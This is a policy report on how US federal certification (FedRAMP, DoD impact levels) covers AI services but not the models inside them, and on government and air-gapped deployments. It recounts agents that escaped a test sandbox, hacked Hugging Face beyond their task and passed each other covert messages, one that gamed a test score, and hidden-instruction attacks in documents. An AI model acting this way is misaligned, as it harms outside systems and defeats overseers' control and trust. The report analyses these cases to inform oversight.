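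FedRAMP assesses only the service, not the model inside it. Under the White House policy that governs the program, set out in FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, its job is to lead "an information security program" and point agencies and vendors to the most important security features. That is a reasonable scope for a small office, but staff who see "certified" next to a model's name may well assume that the model itself has been vetted.

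### GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public on July 9, 2026. Federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise could use them the next day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. OpenAI didn't need a new certification because the existing one covers ChatGPT Enterprise as a service. Agencies could use the new models with controlled unclassified information. In late July, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got access to several of the models, including Sol, the most advanced.

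On July 10, the day agencies got access, AI agents inside OpenAI were sharing login credentials for Hugging Face, a site for publishing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent has to break into software to retrieve a secret answer, called a flag. OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosts internally.

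OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened next. The agents found a flaw in Artifactory that let them send requests to the internet through it. They also used Artifactory to leave each other messages encoded in directory names, although OpenAI had not given them any way to communicate. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Others then used previously unknown software flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for ExploitGym's solutions. Most already had the right flags by then, but they carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the hacking did not raise their scores.

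Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before anyone had publicly identified the source. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. In August, the company described a smaller role for Sol. It said an internal research model had driven the attack, while Sol agents had reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

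Federal staff were not using Sol under the same conditions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor adds to a conversation. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that agencies were unlikely to have received a chatbot prone to hacking. The certification provided no evidence either way. If much of the protection comes from the software around the model, an agency that calls the same model from its own programs may get less protection, even though the certification also covers that route.

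OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, so FedRAMP's incident rules probably did not require it to notify agencies.

On July 23, after the Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman spoke at an industry summit in Washington about companies that say they lack the resources to fix a known, exploitable flaw within days. "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," he said, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). FedRAMP expects providers to begin reducing the risk from the worst internet-facing flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential impact. Waterman announced no enforcement action.

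His advice was sound, but it treated AI as an attacker that vendors must keep out and did not cover what an agency should ask about a model it is buying. On the same day, according to MeriTalk, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. That would help once a model had misbehaved, but it would not help a buyer judge beforehand whether the model was likely to.

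### How the change rules treat a new model

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lists adding models to an approved AI service "without exposing federal customer data to new services" as an example of an "adaptive" change, alongside operating system updates and the replacement of a scanning tool. Agencies hear about adaptive changes only afterwards. If OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as an adaptive change and finished the rollout on July 10, its notice to agencies was due 10 business days later, on July 24, three days after it told the public about Hugging Face.

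FedRAMP treats a new AI capability as "transformative", and requires advance warning of it, if it affects federal data differently from existing services. Its examples are sending the data to a new outside company and training on the data, which both concern where the data goes. By that standard, replacing a model with one that is far more capable, or less honest, is still an "adaptive" change, which needs no advance warning, as long as the new model receives the same data in the same place.

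An agency could argue that a model change is transformative, because under the rules a transformative change also "alters the service risk profile", and a model that can escape a sandbox arguably does. But in draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP said providers were "solely responsible" for classifying their changes and did not require them to consult an assessor about adaptive ones. Under the 2026 rules, providers must keep records of how they decided, which FedRAMP can ask to see. FedRAMP can require advance approval of changes only under a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider.

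The notice must describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers. It must also include the provider's business or security impact analysis and a plan for checking any security indicators that the change affects. The provider doesn't have to report how the new model performed on any test of its behavior.

Agencies used to have more say over model changes. The older rules, preserved in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, also classed a new model as adaptive, but an agency official had to approve the change before it happened. Vendors had to request approval 30 days ahead, according to the National Law Review. After the change, an assessor tested the result, and the official could make the vendor fix it or return to the previous version. The agency's review was also about security, so it would not have revealed how a model behaves when a task is impossible, but it gave the agency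 a chance to ask about this and the power to refuse the change. Under the new process, officials are expected to allow for the risk of later changes when they first authorize the service, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*.

### What a swap would change

The table illustrates what a certification covers, using a hypothetical case in which a vendor replaces the model in a certified service and changes nothing else. For each of five properties an agency might care about, it compares the swap's effect on the property with its effect on the certification evidence.

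| Property | Could the new model change it? | Would the certification evidence change? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | No | No |
| Separation of customers | Only if the vendor trained the model on customers' data | Yes in that case, otherwise no |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in documents | Yes | No |
| Honest reporting of failures | Yes | No |
| Staying within granted scope | Yes | Only after a reportable incident |

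Encryption depends on how the vendor has set up its storage and network connections. A model is a large file of numbers that the vendor's servers load and run, and the same encryption protects the conversations whichever file is loaded. If a new model needs extra servers, the automated checks have to include them, but the required settings are the same.

The **separation of customers** also depends mainly on ordinary software, which decides whose files and past conversations go into a prompt. A model can't reveal another agency's documents if it never receives them. Training is the exception, because a model may memorize some of its training data. FedRAMP's change rules handle this well, because training on federal data is a transformative change that requires advance notice to agencies.

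A company bidding for a contract could hide a line of white text in its proposal telling any AI that reads it to rate the bid highly. A human reviewer wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it like any other text and may obey it. Filters can catch some of these hidden instructions, but whether the model resists the rest depends on its training. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were poor at judging whose instructions to follow. One had decided against running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. None of FedRAMP's 46 indicators measures how readily a model follows instructions it shouldn't, so the evidence would look the same for a model that obeys every hidden line and one that ignores them all.

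The same is true of **honest reporting**. While investigating the incident, OpenAI found that an agent assigned to recreate a software package had exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and submitted the copy for a high score. At an agency, the equivalent might be an agent that can open only 350 of 400 invoices but reports that it has reconciled them all. The service would run normally throughout, and its security logs would contain nothing unusual.

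A service's security depends partly on whether the model **stays within scope**. Isolation and fast patching limit how far a straying agent can get, and a certification is decent evidence of both. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. How hard an agent tries depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that caused most of the trouble were using a very large amount of reasoning effort. A more persistent model strains the same controls more, but the certification evidence would show the difference only after a control had failed.

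The evidence therefore hardly changes in any of the five cases. That is correct for encryption, because nothing relevant has changed, but the evidence for the last three properties stays the same because nobody ever measured them.

### What could fill the gap

Four federal efforts could supply some of the missing evidence, but none yet requires anyone to test a new model's behavior before it reaches agency staff. OMB separately requires testing for high-impact uses.

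The most technical of the four is at NIST, which is writing *overlays* for its catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects the controls that suit a particular technology and adapts them to it. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. By late October 2026, more than a year after the concept paper, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only one further document, an annotated outline. (The title uses "Super Intelligence" because a September executive order told agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The outline covers predictive AI, and NIST (2026) plans to cover generative AI after that and, apparently, agents last.

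Even when finished, the overlays will be guidelines that bind a vendor only if FedRAMP, OMB or an agency adopts them. Their stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That could cover hidden instructions, since a model that obeys them may leak data, but it probably would not cover an agent that exaggerates how many invoices it finished.

Agencies already have a right to ask vendors for documents. In OMB memo M-26-04, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB's director, told agencies what to request whenever they seek offers for a language model:

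- the developer's policy on acceptable use;
- model, system or data cards, which summarize training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to send feedback about bad outputs.

Agencies may also ask for other information, such as the results of bias tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. They are supposed to write these requirements into contracts as material terms, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This gives the memo more force than the other three efforts.

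The memo, however, is narrowly meant to implement an order against "woke AI" by checking that models are truthful and politically neutral. Its truthfulness principle covers answers to factual questions and would be hard to apply to an agent's account of its own work. Still, a good model card also describes other risks, and a footnote lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided the solicitation states this. When a vendor changes the model during a contract, agencies need only "consider" requiring updated documents, so an agency that wants a new card with each new model has to write that into the contract. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

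The government also tests models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, it reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. So evaluators can measure at least one of the three missing properties, and models differ greatly in it.

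In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). The limit was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Participation is voluntary for developers, though OpenAI consulted the government when it previewed GPT-5.6 in late June. Many details of the process were still confidential in August, when Tucker (2026) described it in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a coalition asked the president to release the framework. A confidential review gives an ordinary authorizing official little information, and an agency needs to know about more than national security risks, including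 whether the model is likely to mishandle routine work such as invoices.

Public test results do not automatically affect a certification either. In November 2026, GAO reported that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). No security indicator would reflect this finding, though it is serious evidence about model behavior from a federal auditor.

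The newest effort is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, a set of safety commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

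The audits will cover model safety, which brings them much closer to vetting the model itself than anything in a FedRAMP package. But the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies will also choose their own auditors, which has already caused trouble among FedRAMP's assessors. And an auditor can find a company's controls satisfactory without testing each model the company releases. The audits' usefulness to agencies will depend largely on whether agencies get to read the reports.

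### The argument against vetting every release

FedRAMP had good reasons for giving up advance approval. In proposing the change, it called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the government's adoption of new technology. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argues that notification gives agencies "the latest capabilities without undue delay". It also says that having to ask permission was one of vendors' largest incentives to build separate government versions of their products, which White House policy discourages.

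Frequent releases make the problem worse for AI. OpenAI was offering agencies GPT-5.5 in late April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. A three-month review of GPT-5.5 would have ended after its successor came out. At that pace, agencies would always be at least one model behind.

Older models are not necessarily safer. Vendors often correct bad behavior by training the next model differently. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions. An agency waiting for approval of the next model would still be using one without this training.

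A review might also miss the problem. OpenAI built its test for infrastructure tampering only after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The worst behavior developed over days as many agents found one another's notes, so a short review of a single agent would probably not have produced it.

These objections are strong against making agencies wait for approval, but much weaker against asking vendors for evidence. Vendors already have to send an impact analysis with each notice. They could attach the old and new models' scores on a standard set of tests, for instance on hidden instructions. That would delay nothing, and agencies would at least learn when a new model was worse than the last.

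Agencies can also adopt a new model at different speeds for different jobs. Staff could ask it questions on the first day, while AI agents with access to agency systems stay on the old model until someone has tried the new one on the agents' usual tasks. GPT-5.6 reached HHS staff about two weeks after OpenAI first offered it to federal customers. Whatever the reason for that gap, it was long enough to run an agent through a few hundred old invoices and check its report against the files.

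## Government-specific and air-gapped versions

An agency may want to keep its AI agents on an older model for a few weeks after a new one is released. How much control it has over the timing depends on which version of the product it bought. Versions range from a commercial service with some features switched off to servers in a locked room with no outside connection. More isolated versions let an agency use more sensitive data, but they tend to have older models, fewer features and slower fixes.

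### Four degrees of separation

In a *certified commercial cloud*, the vendor runs the service on shared infrastructure and uses software to keep customers separate. Agency staff log in over the internet. One example is ChatGPT Enterprise for FedRAMP, which OpenAI owns and manages, and describes as a configuration of its ordinary business product.

A *government-only region* is a group of data centers that a cloud company reserves for government bodies and their contractors. Amazon's AWS GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government are the best known. The machines are separate from those the public uses, but they can still connect to the internet.

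A *classified cloud* runs on dedicated machines that agencies can reach only through a classified network. For Secret information, that network is usually SIPRNet, a closed military network. Several agencies can share one classified cloud, and cloud company staff with security clearances maintain it.

An *air-gapped installation* is a separate copy of a cloud on hardware at one site, with no connection to the public internet or the vendor's systems. Google sells one that can stay disconnected "in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*.

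A classified cloud has no internet connection either, and people often call it air-gapped too. The difference matters most for maintenance, because Amazon can update a classified region once for all the agencies that use it, but someone has to carry the update to each air-gapped site.

Some products fall between these settings. Claude for Government has its own government environment, but Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* describes it as "logically isolated" from commercial customers, meaning that software separates the two.

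### The Defense Department's impact levels

The military has its own scale for cloud services. An *impact level* reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or alteration could do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines four of them in its security requirements guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). (The department folded the old levels 1 and 3 into 2 and 4.)

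| Level | Information | FedRAMP starting point | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity unclassified information | Moderate | Certified commercial cloud |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Moderate with military additions, or High | Government-only region |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | High with military additions | Government-only region |
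| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High with additions for classified systems | Classified cloud or air-gapped installation |

DISA's scale stops at Secret. For data classified above Secret, DISA points military customers to cloud services that the intelligence agencies offer. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from the special operations association SOAA, mentions "IL7" networks, but DISA's guide defines no such level.

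At IL5, a cloud company must keep federal data on machines physically separate from those used by non-federal customers, including state and local governments. Federal agencies can share machines if software keeps their data separate. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview* adds that potential access to the data is limited to employees who are US citizens.

An impact level, like a FedRAMP certification, applies to a cloud service, not the model inside it, even when news reports describe a model as having "cleared IL5". DISA grants the service a provisional authorization, and the official responsible for a particular military system then signs an authorization to operate.

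The impact level doesn't specify who operates the machines or whether the model's developer can see what happens on them. A classified cloud and an air-gapped installation can both hold IL6 data but differ on both points.

### What the vendors offer

The table compares the main offerings. The delay is the time between a model's public release and its arrival in the government version.

| Offering | Most sensitive data | Models | Delay | Main gaps |
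|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise for FedRAMP | CUI (FedRAMP Moderate) | Latest GPT family | One day for GPT-5.6 | Only chat mode on the web; no live web search |
| ChatGPT Gov | Depends on the agency's Azure environment | GPT-4o at launch | Depends on Azure | The agency must install and run it |
| Azure OpenAI, Top Secret cloud | Top Secret | GPT-4 at launch | Nearly 14 months | No internet access |
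| Claude for Government | CUI (FedRAMP High) | Commercial Claude models | Usually two days at most | No web or mobile version |
| Claude Gov | Top Secret | Custom Claude models | Unclear | Only for classified networks |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | CUI (IL5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash in spring 2026 | Unclear | Early versions lacked shared work and lasting file storage |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | CUI (IL5) | GPT-5.4 at launch | More than seven weeks for GPT-5.6 | Offline search; some features still to come |
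| Google's air-gapped cloud | Top Secret | Gemini Pro and Flash | Unclear | No internet access |

The restrictions in the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT each limit where federal data can travel or what software can handle it, which is presumably why OpenAI imposed them. Web search uses pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored, so the results may be out of date. Developers can use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only from the command line, in one specific build and with a configuration file they may not change. If an agency finds a fault in that build, it must wait for OpenAI to approve another. An agency also cannot convert its existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace and has to move its users to a new one.

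Agencies can use OpenAI's models with more sensitive data through AWS GovCloud, where OpenAI lists both its API and Codex at FedRAMP High and IL5. GPT-5.4 arrived on GovCloud only in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. By then, customers of the less protected FedRAMP service had had GPT-5.5 for over a month.

Anthropic's government product gets new models faster because of how Google's certification works. Claude for Government sends every prompt to Google's Vertex AI platform, whose FedRAMP High authorization covers the infrastructure regardless of which model runs on it. Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* says that new models will appear in the menu automatically, and that any agency whose policy requires advance notice or an opt-in should ask its representative. Models can therefore change without notice by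 default, which should worry an agency that runs AI agents, although administrators can choose which models each user may access. Amazon is more cautious with the same models and, according to Anthropic, authorizes each one separately for GovCloud. Both clouds have FedRAMP High approval, so an agency can't tell from the certification level alone which practice it is getting.

Claude for Government is not an IL5 environment, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*. An agency that needs IL5 has to use Claude through GovCloud, and an agency with Secret or Top Secret data can use it through Amazon's classified regions. In FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026), Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of global public sector, said the company was preparing to offer its Mythos and Opus models "on the high side", meaning on classified networks.

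Google's air-gapped cloud already had a Top Secret authorization when it received one for Secret in May 2025. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* includes Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and audit logging, but does not give the models' version numbers. Google also offers a portable appliance in a rugged case. Its announcement, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level* (Leigh Palmer, 2025), lists speech recognition, translation and reading text from images as built-in AI services, but not Gemini. A unit in the field may therefore have much weaker AI than its headquarters.

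### What ChatGPT Gov was certified for

ChatGPT Gov has caused some confusion. When it launched in January 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov to accelerate government adoption of AI* (2025) said it met "the highest internal security standards", which sounds like a certification.

ChatGPT Gov had no security approval of its own. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) mentions IL5, FedRAMP High, and rules for criminal justice records and arms exports, but as requirements that agencies could "more easily manage" by hosting the product themselves. ChatGPT Gov is a front end, meaning the web pages and account controls that staff see. An agency installs it in its own Azure account, and it sends prompts to models that Microsoft runs there. Any approval belonged to the Azure environment, and the agency still had to authorize the front end and Azure together. In the same announcement,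 OpenAI said it was still seeking FedRAMP approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it managed itself.

Agencies could install ChatGPT Gov in either Azure's commercial cloud or Azure Government, so two agencies using it could have quite different protection.

OpenAI was also "evaluating" whether to bring ChatGPT Gov to Azure's classified regions. Microsoft had already put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud in May 2024, and in April 2025 it announced that its Azure OpenAI service had approval at every classification level.

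### GenAI.mil and its critics

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's portal to several vendors' models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini for Government, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Two months later, the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced that it would add ChatGPT. Staff got access to ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, along with Grok for Government from Elon Musk's xAI.

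GenAI.mil has IL5 approval, but users may not enter every kind of CUI. Navy guidance bars personally identifiable information and protected health information, according to Military Times (2026). A portal with IL5 approval can also have a link to the outside. When GenAI.mil launched, the Department of War promoted Gemini's ability to check its answers against Google Search.

ChatGPT Mil, the military version, offers chat, stored files, projects and custom assistants. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT Mil was running a 5.4 model and that GPT-5.6 Terra would come "soon" (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). GPT-5.6, including the more advanced Sol, had been available to civilian agencies since July.

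Users have complained more about missing features than about old models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and says they get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to other software, build agents with it or use it inside email. The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares two sets of tools, so it is poor evidence about the models. But missing features are a plausible explanation, because someone who has to copy text in and out of a chat window loses most of the benefit of an agent.

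Others had better access. In a review that DefenseScoop published in the spring, a user listed a programming interface among the new features but also complained of "clunky workarounds". In July 2026, the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The department had probably opened these features to only some offices.

The department also shut down NIPRGPT, an Air Force experiment with 700,000 users, in December 2025 to make way for the portal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. One defense official considered NIPRGPT more capable than the early GenAI.mil. Some of that capability may have come from looser controls, since the Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over cybersecurity and data governance concerns.

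If an approved tool lacks features that staff need, they may return to unapproved tools. An agency therefore has a security reason to add those features, even though each new connection gives an intruder or a misbehaving AI agent another system to reach.

### Getting a model onto an isolated network

A commercial vendor can replace a model by loading a new file onto its own servers. On an isolated network, people have to bring everything in. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes roughly these steps:

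1. Google checks that the site has enough space, power and cooling, and a hardware company delivers finished racks of servers.
2. Staff use a computer with internet access to download the software and copy it to a portable drive.
3. They take the drive to the isolated network and upload the files.
4. They verify each file against a *checksum*, a short code computed from its contents, and then install it.

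A checksum reliably detects accidental damage, because a file that changed in transit will almost certainly produce a different one. It detects tampering only if the expected checksum came by a route the attacker didn't control, since someone who can replace a file on a drive can also replace a checksum stored beside it. Google accepts either SHA256 or MD5 checksums. Researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so a careful agency would use SHA256 and add a digital signature.

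The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, have to travel the same way. A frontier model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, and they are the vendor's most valuable property. A customer with the hardware in its own building might try to copy them. Google also sells a connected version of its local cloud. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes how that version protects the weights. The model runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, which keeps memory encrypted while in use, and *remote attestation* verifies that a computer is running approved software before it receives anything secret.

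Such concerns may help explain why few vendors offered local installation at first. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that Gemini would be the first proprietary frontier model available on customers' premises, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support this for their latest models.

Local hardware also limits which model a site can use. A public cloud can spread heavy demand over many data centers, but an isolated site has only the chips in its racks. A larger model may not fit, or may be too slow when many people use it at once. In 2026 Google was discussing adding racks of graphics processors at classified sites and using its own AI chips there for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026).

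The people who install and maintain the system need security clearances, which can take months to obtain, so the engineer who best understands a fault may not be allowed to work on the affected machine.

All this slows updates. On January 26, 2026, Google Cloud (2026) released a version of its air-gapped software with an operating system image dated December 10. The security patches were therefore 47 days old before any customer could start transferring them to its air-gapped systems, whereas FedRAMP gives providers only days to start addressing the worst internet-facing flaws. A machine with no internet connection can wait longer for patches, but the delay leaves more unpatched flaws for an intruder who does get in.

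### Models tuned for national security work

Most "government" versions contain the same models as the public product. Claude for Government, for example, runs the commercial Claude models, whereas Claude Gov is a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. Agencies were already using the Claude Gov models when Anthropic announced them in June 2025. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in Top Secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

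Anthropic said the models understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to national security, interpret cybersecurity data better, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

The change in refusals makes sense. Someone who pastes a document marked Secret into a public chatbot is probably mishandling it, and a cautious model might well decline to help. On a classified network the same marking is routine, and a refusal only stops an analyst from working. But the tuned model can't verify which network it is on, and it would discuss a stolen document on a thief's computer just as readily. It is therefore important that Anthropic limits access to customers in classified environments.

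A model that refuses less often in one area can still refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but the announcement gives no results. Customers have reason to ask for them, because Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training, even on harmless examples, could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. An agency could check for this with two sets of prompts, one of ordinary classified tasks that the public model wrongly refuses and another of requests that both models should refuse. The tuned model should do better on the first set and no worse on the second.

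ChatGPT Mil is harder to classify. The Department of War describes it as "tailored to warfighter needs", but the tailoring it lists is all product features. OpenAI says the models on GenAI.mil have safeguards at both the model and platform level. Neither statement shows that OpenAI retrained the model for military use.

### The same agent in four settings

Suppose a defense agency builds an agent to process vehicle inspection reports. It copies the serial number and any faults from each report into a database and drafts a weekly summary of which vehicles are ready for use. One contractor's report contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to mark the whole fleet as ready.

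The table shows what would change if the agency ran this agent in each setting. The repair times are estimates based on the delays described above.

| Setting | Who can read its transcripts | Who can repair the model, and how soon | Which attacks remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified commercial cloud | The agency and some of the vendor's staff | The vendor, in hours or days | Hidden instructions, stolen logins, break-ins at the vendor, leaks through web tools |
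| Government-only region | The agency and a restricted group of the cloud company's staff | The vendor and the cloud company, in days or weeks | The same, though outsiders share fewer systems with the agency |
| Classified cloud | The agency and the cloud company's cleared operators | The vendor makes the repair and cleared staff bring it in, in weeks or months | Hidden instructions, insiders, tampered updates |
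| Air-gapped installation | The agency and any cleared contractor who runs the site | The vendor makes the repair and staff carry it to the site, in weeks or months | Hidden instructions, insiders, tampered updates or drives |

The hidden line is a threat in all four settings because it arrives in a document the agent is supposed to read. In the commercial cloud, a similar line could also lead an agent with web access to send the inspection data to an outside address. An air gap would prevent that, but the false readiness figures would still reach commanders.

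A product's terms can change the second column. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), Claude for Government keeps conversation history on the employee's own computer, leaves conversations out of the usage data that administrators can export, and requires two people's approval for sensitive operations on Anthropic's side. This is good for privacy, but an agency's security team would have to collect records from individual laptops to find out whether the hidden line had fooled other employees' agents too.

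The third column applies only to faults in the model. In every setting, the agency can stop the agent, revoke its permission to edit the database, and restore an earlier copy within minutes if it has planned for this. It might also strip invisible text from reports. But only the developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions better, and the air-gapped site will be among the last to benefit. The agency could instead switch to another vendor's model, but that is slow too. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move about 90% of its classified work off Claude.

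### Whether an air gap makes a model safe

An air gap is strong protection against some dangers. A vendor's staff can't browse conversations on a network they can't reach, and a criminal with a stolen password can't log in from abroad. An air gap also limits what a misbehaving agent can do to outsiders. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a truly isolated network.

They could still have left each other messages on the package server, because it was inside OpenAI's own network. An air gap doesn't limit an agent's access to systems on its own side, and on a classified network those systems may hold some of the government's most sensitive files. Even staff with the right clearance are allowed to see only what their work requires. If an agent with a broad search permission copies details of one secret program into a summary for people on another, it has caused a security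 breach even though nothing left the network.

The air gap is also incomplete, because people regularly carry files across it. In 2008, malicious software on a flash drive got into the Defense Department's classified networks. An air-gapped model needs file transfers for its updates and often for the documents it works on. Each transfer gives an attacker a chance to bring in a hidden instruction or a tampered file.

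Besides protecting secrets, isolation keeps the model the same until someone replaces it. An agency can therefore test it at length and know that staff are using the version it tested, while commercial customers may have only a day for testing. The drawback is that known faults also remain until the next delivery.

The more serious drawback is that the vendor can no longer see what its model does. OpenAI reconstructed the Hugging Face incident from its own records, which it would not have had if the agents had run on a customer's isolated network. An agency that installs a model locally should also ask which safeguards in the vendor's software come with it, because some may depend on the vendor's servers.

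Google's air-gapped cloud includes audit logging, so an agency can keep its own records, but it needs cleared staff with the time and skill to read them. If the staff find a fault, they can't just send the vendor the transcript, because it may be classified. They will have to reproduce the fault with invented documents on an unclassified system, or bring a vendor employee with the right clearance to the site.

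## Rules for the data that goes into and comes out of a model

An isolated network limits who can reach an agency's data. Data rules govern what staff may put into a model, whether the vendor may train on it, how long anyone may keep it and whether the public can ask to see the model's output. These rules matter most in ordinary unclassified work. Suppose a caseworker at a federal benefits agency wants a one-page summary of a claimant's file, which contains a Social Security number, bank statements and letters from two doctors. One day she pastes the file into the assistant her agency has approved. Another day that assistant is down, so she pastes the file into the public ChatGPT website using her own account.

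### What staff may enter

No government-wide list specifies what staff may type into a chatbot. Under the binding rule, which was also the basis for the 2023 bans, staff may enter nonpublic information only into a system that an authorizing official has approved for information of that sensitivity. For example, a benefits file is controlled unclassified information (CUI), so a caseworker needs an assistant authorized to hold CUI.

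Even then, her agency may forbid it, because agencies write their own policies on generative AI. Some exclude information that the system is certified to hold, as the Navy does with personal and health information on GenAI.mil. She therefore has to know the policy as well as the product. Software can catch some mistakes, for example by detecting the pattern of a Social Security number and blocking the paste.

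The Privacy Act of 1974 also bars an agency from disclosing files about individuals outside the agency without their written consent, unless an exception applies. Agencies routinely publish exceptions that cover their contractors, but a company does not become a contractor because an employee uses its consumer website. An employee who willfully makes a disclosure she knows the act forbids commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $5,000. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a caseworker who pasted a file into such a website only to get a summary, but her agency would have to treat the disclosure as a possible privacy breach.

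In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA helps the rest of the civilian government defend its networks. Four Homeland Security officials told Politico that none of the files were classified and that Gottumukkala had special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for other employees. They said automated sensors flagged several uploads in the first week of August 2025. Senior officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but Politico could not establish what they concluded.

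CISA did not deny the uploads. Its spokesperson said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", and that the use was short and limited and ended in mid-July, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings in August. Permission to use a tool doesn't change which documents may go into it. Homeland Security already had DHSChat, so Gottumukkala had an approved alternative. The sensors worked at least well enough for someone to discover the uploads.

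### Whether the vendor may train on it

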